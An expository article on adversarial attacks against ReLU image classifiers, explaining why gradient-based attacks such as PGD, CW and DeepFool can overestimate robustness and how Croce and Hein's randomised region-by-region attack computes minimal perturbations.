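# Randomised gradient-free attacks on ReLU networks and what they show about overestimated robustness

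## What does an attack measure when it tests a network's robustness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier's decision changes. In the familiar cases from image recognition, an attacker alters the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph in ways a person would hardly notice, and the neural network gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, but Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the field is older than deep learning and had already studied attacks on email spam filters.

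A classifier is robust to the extent that small changes to its input don't change its decisions. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the network and counting how often the attack succeeds. But the count depends on the attack as well as the network, so a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

### Distance and robust accuracy

To call a change to an image "slight", we need to measure its size. An image with $d$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a change to it is a vector $\delta$. Most papers measure the size of $\delta$ with one of two norms. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels change. In MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a change of size 0.1 in the l-infinity norm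 and 2.8 in the l2 norm. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a change of size 1 in both. A limit of 0.3 therefore allows quite different changes under the two norms, and neither norm matches human perception very well.

A network outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on image $x$, and $c$ for the class the network picks. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change that alters the decision, which makes it the solution of

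$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $p$ is 2 or infinity and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. At the solution two classes tie for the highest score, so the changed image sits on the decision boundary. The size of $\delta$ is the distance from the original image to the nearest valid image on that boundary.

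Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ summarises these distances in a single figure for the whole network. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$. An image counts if the network classifies the unchanged image correctly and the minimal adversarial perturbation is larger than $\epsilon$.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

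A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at one image, because it produces an adversarial example that anyone can check by running the network on it. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within $\epsilon$ or the search missed it. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the share that are truly robust, since it includes all the robust images plus an unknown number of misses. Proof methods give a lower bound, because an image with a valid proof is certainly robust, but an image without one may be robust too. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an evaluator's choice as one between these two bounds, and adds that an upper bound may be of little use if the attack behind it often fails.

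An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose a network classifies ten test images correctly and we know the true l2 distance from each image to the decision boundary. The second row gives the distances an attack returns.

| Test image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
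| Distance the attack found | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

At $\epsilon = 1.5$ four of the ten images are truly robust, so the robust accuracy is 40%. The attack gives 60% because it overestimates the distance for images 3 and 5. At $\epsilon = 2.0$ the true robust accuracy is 20% and the attack gives 40%. Yet on six of the ten images the attack came within 0.1 of the true distance. An attack can be nearly perfect on most inputs and still greatly overestimate robust accuracy if, for the few inputs with large errors, the true distance is below $\epsilon$ and the distance the attack finds is above it.

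If a proof method certifies images 9 and 10 at $\epsilon = 1.5$ and runs out of time on the rest, the robust accuracy must lie between 20% and 60%. Running a second attack and keeping the smaller distance for each image can lower the 60% upper bound but never raise it, so evaluators have good reason to use several attacks.

Real evaluations have gone wrong in this way. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image. A weak attack can also hide a loss of robustness. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained a network further on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, a crude attack that takes one step along the gradient. When they measured robustness with that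 same attack, the gain looked larger than it did under their own more accurate attack, and a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data did not show up.

### ReLU networks and their gradients

All of these attacks rely on the gradient, which has a simple structure in ReLU networks, the most common kind of neural network. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result, $t$. In a ReLU network that function is $\max(0, t)$. If $t$ is positive, the unit is on and outputs $t$ unchanged. If $t$ is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero.

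An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its outputs are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + b$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $b$. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called a linear region. The whole network is piecewise affine, made of flat pieces that meet without gaps. With one input and two hidden units, the function might be $\max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1)$. Its slope is 0 below $x=0$, 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, and 2 above $x=1$. Two units have four combinations of on and off, but only three occur here.

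The gradient of an output lists, for each pixel, how fast that output rises as the pixel gets brighter. It is constant inside a linear region, where it is a row of $V$, and jumps when the input crosses into the next region. Many attacks instead follow the gradient of the loss. The loss is a single number that training is meant to reduce, and it is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Either gradient describes the network only within the current linear region and gives no information about the slope in the next one.

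### Three standard attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs the loss inside the allowed ball, the set of images within $\epsilon$ of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the rule

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the ball. This is the l-infinity version. Every pixel moves up or down by $\alpha$, and the projection clips any pixel that has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. In the l2 version the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shortens $\delta$ whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. Since the climb can end on a poor local peak, attackers repeat it from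 other random starting points, and each fresh run is a restart. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of a few images and found that the final losses bunched closely together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do significantly better, while granting that isolated higher peaks might exist.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for a small change directly. For a chosen wrong class $t$, its l2 version uses gradient descent to minimise

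$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{k \neq t} f_k(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\ 0\right).$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once class $t$ has at least tied for the highest score. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size. If $c$ is too small, the search stays near the original image and never crosses the boundary, while a value that is too large makes $δ$ larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore choose $c$ by binary search, with up to 10,000 descent steps for each value. A change of variables keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum and propose restarts as a remedy.

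DeepFool is much faster, and it starts from the case where the answer is known. If a classifier is affine, its decision boundaries are flat and the nearest point on one follows from a formula. For each rival class $k$, let $w_k = \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x)$. The distance to the boundary with class $k$ is $|f_k(x) - f_c(x)| / \|w_k\|_2$, so one picks the class $l$ with the smallest distance and moves by

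$$r = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l.$$

DeepFool applies this formula to a real network as though the network were affine everywhere, takes the step, recomputes the gradients at the new point, and repeats until the decision changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. Their paper states that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. In a ReLU network, the formula is exact only while the step stays inside the current linear region.

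PGD searches for an adversarial example within a fixed $\epsilon$. On the ten invented images, a run at $\epsilon = 1.5$ would give ten yes-or-no results, and the evaluator would have to run it again for $\epsilon = 2.0$. CW and DeepFool instead try to minimise the perturbation, so a single run fills the table's second row. The evaluator can then count from that row to get the robust accuracy at any $\epsilon$.

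### Training a network against an attack

Adversarial training uses an attack as part of the defence. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead aimed to reduce the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the ball:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

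In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Each training step uses PGD to perturb the current batch of images, then updates the weights as usual to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

On MNIST, with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, the fast gradient sign method reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under the same attack. Stronger attacks lowered its score further, to 93.2% for PGD with 40 steps and 89.3% for PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. These three scores under attack are all upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, and they don't show how much further a stronger attack could lower the score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD when each pixel could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

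PGD is an awkward test for such a network because it also generated the training examples. Training may have moved the decision boundary away from the images, as intended. It may also have left adversarial examples in place but made them hard to find using gradients, which is called gradient masking.

### Why not compute the distance exactly?

An exact answer would end the uncertainty, but computing it is infeasible for most networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable in every case as the network grows. Finding the minimal adversarial perturbation is at least as hard. The difficulty is that each unit can be on or off, so $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ activation patterns. The problem is easy once the pattern is fixed, but the textbook *Introduction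 to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a straightforward solver may end up going through all of them. For 300 units, that is about $10^{90}$ cases.

This describes the worst case, and some methods do far better on particular networks. Reluplex delays guessing whether each unit is on or off for as long as it can, and Katz and colleagues found that many units never needed a guess. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. But image classifiers can have thousands or even millions of units. Complete verifiers, which given enough time either find an adversarial example within a bound or prove that none exists, therefore worked only on small networks, and people relied on attacks for larger ones.

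Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, proposed an intermediate method that solves the minimal-perturbation problem inside one linear region at a time and chooses the regions at random. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, tested a faster version on an adversarially trained MNIST network. At an l2 distance of 2.0, the best of PGD, CW and DeepFool gave a robust accuracy of 53.6%, while the new attack reduced it to 3.2%. The standard attacks, one of them run with 10,000 restarts, had therefore missed adversarial examples for about half of the test images.

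## Why can a gradient-based attack miss an adversarial example?

PGD, CW and DeepFool base each step on the gradient at the current point, which describes the network only within the current linear region. If the nearest adversarial example lies in another region, the gradient may point in a different direction or contain no information about it. All three attacks can fail this way even on a network with only two hidden units.

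### A network with two hidden units

Take an input with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and ignore the rule that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score. Suppose it is

$$g(x) = 1.4 - 0.2\max(0,\ x_1+2) - 3\max(0,\ x_2-0.5),$$

so the decision changes when $g$ is 0 or less. At the input $(0,0)$ the $x_1$ unit is on and outputs 2, the $x_2$ unit is off, and the margin is $1.4 - 0.4 = 1$. The gradient of the margin there is $(-0.2,\ 0)$. Raising $x_1$ lowers the margin slowly, and a small change to $x_2$ does nothing.

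PGD, started from the input with an l2 limit of 1, moves along the $x_1$ axis to the edge of the disc at $(1,0)$, where the margin is 0.8. It stays there because every further step leaves the disc and the projection brings it back. An evaluator would count this input as robust at $\epsilon = 1$.

DeepFool divides the margin by the slope, $1/0.2$, and moves 5 units to the right. The margin at $(5,0)$ is 0, so DeepFool returns a perturbation of length 5. Its linear approximation is exact here because the whole path lies in one linear region, and $(5,0)$ is the nearest point of the decision boundary within that region. CW, started from the unchanged input, moves along the same line and ends at the same point.

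But the input $(0,\ 0.84)$ has a margin of $-0.02$. Once $x_2$ passes 0.5, the $x_2$ unit turns on and the margin falls fifteen times as fast as it does along $x_1$. Solving the problem in the region where both units are on shows that the nearest adversarial example is about 0.83 away, so DeepFool overestimates the distance sixfold.

PGD would still fail with more steps or a different step size, because the $x_2$ component of the gradient is exactly zero at every point it visits. Restarting from a point drawn uniformly from the disc can help, because that point has $x_2 > 0.5$ about 20% of the time, and from there the gradient leads quickly across the boundary. With ten such restarts, all would fail about 11% of the time, and with twenty, about 1%.

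This remedy can fail when the input has many dimensions. Suppose the input had 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and still only $x_2$ led to the exit. The length of a random point in a 784-dimensional ball of radius 1 is spread over all the coordinates, so a typical coordinate has size about $1/28$, or 0.036. The chance that $x_2$ exceeds 0.5 is below $10^{-49}$, so no feasible number of restarts would find the exit.

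The odds are much better under an l-infinity limit of 1, because each pixel of the starting point varies independently between $-1$ and 1, so $x_2$ exceeds 0.5 a quarter of the time however many dimensions the input has. But if a unit turned on only when ten particular pixels all exceeded 0.5, only about one start in a million would turn it on.

### Units that are off pass back nothing

The problem in the example comes from how a computer calculates gradients. It works backwards from the output to the input, multiplying by the slope of each hidden unit on the way. A ReLU unit's slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so an off unit contributes nothing to the gradient, however much the loss would rise if the unit turned on.

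*Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways the gradient of a ReLU unit can mislead an attack. In "wrong blocking", the unit is only just off and turning it on would help the attacker, but no gradient passes through it. In "over transmission", the unit is barely on and the attacker would gain by lowering its output. The gradient passes through at full strength, although the output can fall only slightly before it reaches zero.

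Liu and colleagues' remedy changes the backward calculation but not the network's decisions. It ranks the blocked units by how close they are to turning on and how much the loss would increase, then treats a small share of them as on. Treating all of them as on would badly distort the gradient in a large network. In the two-unit network, the remedy would change the direction of attack from $(0.2,\ 0)$ to $(0.2,\ 3)$, which leads straight to the nearest adversarial example. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it let several existing attacks find smaller l2 perturbations. It is still a heuristic, and the ranking can miss a unit the attack needs.

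### Large scores and the cross-entropy loss

An attack can also fail inside a single linear region, where the gradients of the class scores are exact and useful. PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The network turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities by the softmax rule, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of this loss:

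$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0. Multiplying all the scores by a large positive constant pushes $p_y$ towards 1 on every correctly classified image. It doesn't change any decision, so the adversarial examples stay the same.

In the two-unit network, with one rival class, the rival's probability at the input is about 0.27. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 reduces it to roughly $e^{-1000}$, which is smaller than any positive number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent. The computer stores it as zero, so the gradient of the loss is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The l-infinity version of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it still works when the gradient is tiny but not when it is exactly zero.

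Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and the attack achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss, with divisors of 10, 100 and 1,000, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a second example, a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. PGD on the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and also using a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. The paper's own attack, FAB, uses differences between scores and gave 0.3% without any rescaling. Pang and colleagues had warned that cross-entropy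 was a poor loss for attacking their network and had claimed only 31.4%, using PGD on a loss of their own, but even that was far too high.

CW and DeepFool mostly avoid this problem because they use the scores directly. In DeepFool's formula, the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. CW's penalty grows with the scores, so an extreme rescaling could unbalance the two terms of its objective, but it has no exponential to round to zero. Both attacks can still miss the nearest adversarial example, as the two-unit network showed.

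### Step size and number of steps

The user must choose PGD's step size, and a value that works well for one network may work poorly for another. If the steps are very short, the attack tends to settle on the nearest peak of the loss or run out of steps before making much progress. If they are very long, it can repeatedly jump over a narrow peak. In the rescaled attack on the network of Pang and colleagues, the whole difference between 12.9% and 2.5% came from changing the step size from a tenth of $\epsilon$ to half of $\epsilon$.

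Running an attack for more steps does little to make up for a poorly chosen step size. In their paper on parameter-free attacks, Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move, on robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They tried seven step sizes, from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$. The loss tended to level off early, at a lower value than it reached with a variant that shrinks its steps automatically. An evaluation with 1,000 steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 50.

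### Logit pairing and a loss surface full of peaks

Step size, step count and restarts all affected measured robustness in one of the clearest cases of overestimation. In 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed several training penalties on a network's logits (its class scores). Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired training images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both add little computation because neither needs adversarial examples during training. Adversarial logit pairing requires more, since it penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.

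Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested all three methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Kannan and colleagues had not released their networks for the two methods that need less computation, so Mosbach's team trained new ones on MNIST with the same architecture. They attacked 1,000 test images with an l-infinity limit of 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale (0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale).

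The default PGD attack took 40 steps of size 2.55, for a total distance of 102. That is enough to get from the original image to the edge of the allowed ball, but not to cross the ball, which is 153 wide. After a grid search over the number and size of steps, Mosbach and colleagues used 200 steps of size 50, first in a single run and then with 10,000 restarts.

| How the MNIST network was trained | Accuracy on clean images | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one run | Tuned PGD, 10,000 restarts |
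|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, otherwise clean images | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, the better step settings removed about 32 percentage points of apparent robustness, and the restarts removed another 34. The full attack can take two million gradient steps on one image, compared with 40 for the default. Few evaluators would have tried an attack that long unless they already suspected a problem.

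To see why the attack needed so many restarts, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss over a random two-dimensional slice around an image. The networks trained with logit penalties had distorted loss surfaces with many local peaks. They also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images. A loss above $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, guarantees that the attack has succeeded, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the nine other classes must have a higher one. On some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high. An attack with one run, or even twenty, would probably have failed on those images and made them look robust.

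They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss by running the network on randomly altered inputs, without computing derivatives. One run left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy, making SPSA a stronger attack than default PGD but weaker than a single run of tuned PGD. Avoiding derivatives is evidently not enough when the loss surface is bumpy, because SPSA still has to climb that surface.

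The pattern also held on CIFAR-10, where, with a perturbation limit of 16, the accuracy of the logit-squeezing network fell from 27.0% under default PGD to 1.7% under the strongest attack. For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues had released a network trained with adversarial logit pairing. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under attacks that aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class.

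Adversarial training did much better, with 88.0% accuracy on MNIST after 10,000 restarts, and adversarial logit pairing alone scored similarly. These figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the small advantage of adversarial logit pairing was real or came from the same distortion of the loss surface.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

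All these situations count as gradient masking, whatever their cause. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the narrower term obfuscated gradients for cases where a defence's design makes masking unavoidable. They distinguished three types and found a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence passes the image through an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. An attacker can get around this by running the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but replacing that operation with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence only cleans up the image slightly, the identity function often works as the replacement.

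Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the image each time, so each gradient reflects one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that repeatedly feed the output of one neural-network computation into the next, which acts like an extremely deep network. The attacker rewrites the problem in new variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through this loop.

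Athalye and colleagues applied this to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six completely, leaving each defence on its own with between 0% and 9% accuracy, and partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy.

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that passed. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% they had reported. Athalye and colleagues judged that it did not obfuscate gradients under l-infinity attacks, the kind the network had trained against, but noted that such training gives only limited robustness under other norms.

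They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger $\epsilon$ does not raise the success rate.

Each sign suggests that the attack is underperforming, so an evaluator who sees one has good reason to distrust the result. The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence that the result is reliable. Athalye and colleagues said the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that people had nevertheless begun to treat it as a sufficient test, and argued that it could not be conclusive.

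The two-unit network shows how gradient masking can go undetected. Adversarial examples make up about 4% of the disc around the input, so random sampling would find one within a hundred or so tries and reveal the masking. In the 784-pixel version, their share is so small that sampling would never find one. Other checks would miss the masking too, because an attack without a distance limit succeeds, at distance 5, and one step does no better than many. The gradient is correct everywhere it exists, and nobody designed the network to mask it.

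### Random networks, where the gradient does work

A series of theorems suggests that gradient-based attacks can be reliable on some ReLU networks, despite the failures described so far. The theorems cover networks whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, as they are before training, and which classify inputs by the sign of a single output.

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with $d$ inputs, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. If $w$ is random and $d$ is large, $w$ is almost perpendicular to any given $x$, so $|f(x)|$ is only about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ and the distance is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a 784-pixel image with $\|x\| = 28$, the distance is about 1, and a single step along the gradient can cover it.

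Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With high probability, following the gradient in sufficiently small steps changes the decision after a path of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof compares the size of the output with the size of the gradient. For an input scaled to length $\sqrt{d}$, the output is at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$. The gradient's length is at least some constant throughout a ball around the input, whose radius is proportional to $\sqrt{\log d}$. Because the gradient never gets short, following it must bring the output through zero before the path leaves the ball.

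The gradient stays large because such a short move turns off only about $\log d$ of the units that were firmly on in each layer. Many more stay on, and their random weights are enough to propagate the gradient. The attack crosses ReLU kinks along the way, but they can't stop it.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) strengthened the result by showing that one step is enough in the two-layer case. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. Both papers attribute the result to the networks being almost linear near a typical input. The gradient jumps between linear regions, but its total change over the relevant distance is small compared with the gradient itself. When a network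 is this close to linear, a step along the gradient reaches an adversarial example by close to the shortest route.

The theorem's proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than at least the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, so the theorem describes very wide networks in the limit and gives no guarantee for any network in use. It also requires depth to stay fixed. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and small adversarial perturbations become unlikely.

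Later, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that small adversarial perturbations also exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

He considers all the rotated versions of an input. A random network gives each decision to a sizeable share of them, and in high dimensions almost every rotation lies close to any set of that size. So the original input has a close neighbour that gets a different decision. The proof doesn't use gradients or provide a way to find that neighbour.

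In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed that a single gradient step finds a perturbation of nearly the smallest possible size, with probability at least 95%. Their proof needs smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, but they conjecture that similar ideas would.

### Is the architecture or the training to blame?

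Random networks also have ReLU kinks, yet the theorems show that in the cases they cover, the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Kinks alone are therefore not enough to defeat gradient-based attacks. The two-unit network is misleading because of its weights, which give the unit that is off at the input fifteen times the influence of the one that is on. Random weights spread influence over many units, so it is very unlikely that reaching the only nearby adversarial example would depend on a single unit that is off.

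The logit-pairing study gives more direct evidence, because Mosbach and colleagues held the architecture fixed and changed only the training. Default PGD reduced the ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy to 0.0% but left the one trained with logit squeezing at 70.6%, though both had almost the same accuracy on clean images. Training can also make the scores so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, with no change to the architecture.

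Architecture still matters in two ways. Some defences obstruct gradients by design, for example with a rounding step or a random transformation. ReLU units also make it easy for training to hide an adversarial example from a gradient-based attack, because a unit that is off passes back a gradient of exactly zero, while a smooth activation function would still pass back a small one. Adversarially trained MNIST networks can contain units that ignore a pixel until it has changed by some threshold, much as the $x_2$ unit does.

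The theorems cannot show how far a particular kind of training moves a network away from the near-linear behaviour of random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues named this as an open question. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. For most of 1,000 images, scaled to length 28, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. But they did not compute the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the experiment can't show whether much closer ones existed.

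Gradient-based attacks on ordinarily trained networks were good but uneven where an exact answer was available for comparison. On a small MNIST network, Croce and Hein found in 2018 that CW came close to the minimal perturbation for about 70% of 50 images and missed it by a clear margin for the rest, by 45% in the worst case. Errors on ordinarily trained networks therefore seem to be moderate. The large errors in this section all come from networks trained or modified to withstand attack.

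This is to be expected when a training method or published defence is judged by whether a gradient-based attack fails. Either can pass that test by moving the decision boundary farther from the inputs or by making the boundary harder to find by following gradients.

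## How is the smallest adversarial change found inside one linear region?

To search one linear region, Croce and Hein's attack needs the network's affine formula in that region and the inequalities that define the region's boundaries. Both follow from the activation pattern.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

Take a network with two hidden layers, where layer $l$ has a weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ and a vector of constants $b^{(l)}$. The first layer computes $W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$ and applies the ReLU to every entry. For a given input $x$, multiplying by a diagonal matrix $\Sigma^{(1)}$ has the same effect, if the diagonal has a 1 for each unit that is on at $x$ and a 0 for each unit that is off. With a matrix of this kind for each hidden layer, the network becomes

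$$f(x) = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}\left(W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}\left(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}\right) + b^{(2)}\right) + b^{(3)}.$$

The two $\Sigma$ matrices depend on $x$ only through its activation pattern, so they are the same for any other input $z$ with that pattern. Multiplying out the brackets gives $f(z) = Vz + a$, with

$$V = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}W^{(1)}, \qquad a = W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}b^{(1)} + W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}b^{(2)} + b^{(3)}.$$

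The attack does use derivatives, since the rows of $V$ are the gradients of the class scores. It is gradient-free only in the sense that it doesn't descend along the gradient of a loss.

In the two-unit network of the previous section, the values entering the two ReLUs at $(0,0)$ are 2 and $-0.5$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ is therefore $(1, 0)$, the $x_2$ term drops out, and the margin is $1.4 - 0.2(x_1+2) = 1 - 0.2x_1$.

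Croce and Hein worked this out for fully connected networks, and Croce and colleagues extended it to the other layers common in image classifiers. Convolutions, average pooling and skip connections (which carry values past one or more layers) are already affine, so they need no special treatment. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each small group, so its matrix has a single 1 in each row, at the position of the current largest value.

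### The limits of the region

The formula holds only until a unit switches on or off. Write $V^{(l)}_i z + a^{(l)}_i$ for the value entering the ReLU of unit $i$ in layer $l$, which is affine in $z$ once the patterns of the earlier layers are fixed. Let $s^{(l)}_i$ be 1 if the unit is on at $x$ and $-1$ if it is off. The linear region of $x$ is

$$Q(x) = \left\{ z : \ s^{(l)}_i\left(V^{(l)}_i z + a^{(l)}_i\right) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every hidden unit } i \text{ in every layer } l \right\}.$$

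Each hidden unit gives one inequality that confines $z$ to one side of a flat surface, so the region is a polytope. At $(0,0)$ in the two-unit network, the inequalities are $x_1 \ge -2$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$. A max-pooling layer adds more inequalities, because the largest value in each group has to stay the largest. If the value entering a ReLU is zero, the input lies on the border between two regions, where their formulas give the same scores.

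The meaning of "linear region" varies. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call $Q(x)$ an activation region and reserve "linear region" for a connected area where the network's gradient is constant. A linear region in this sense can combine several activation regions, for instance where every unit in a layer is off, and it need not be convex. The attack needs activation regions, which are always convex.

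### One convex problem for each wrong class

Suppose the network assigns the original image $x$ to class $c$, and the attacker wants to search the region that contains some other point $y$. The formula $f(z) = Vz + a$ and the inequalities now come from the activation pattern of $y$, but the attacker still measures distance from $x$. For each wrong class $k$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad (V_k - V_c)(x+\delta) + a_k - a_c \ge 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d, \quad x+\delta \in Q(y).$$

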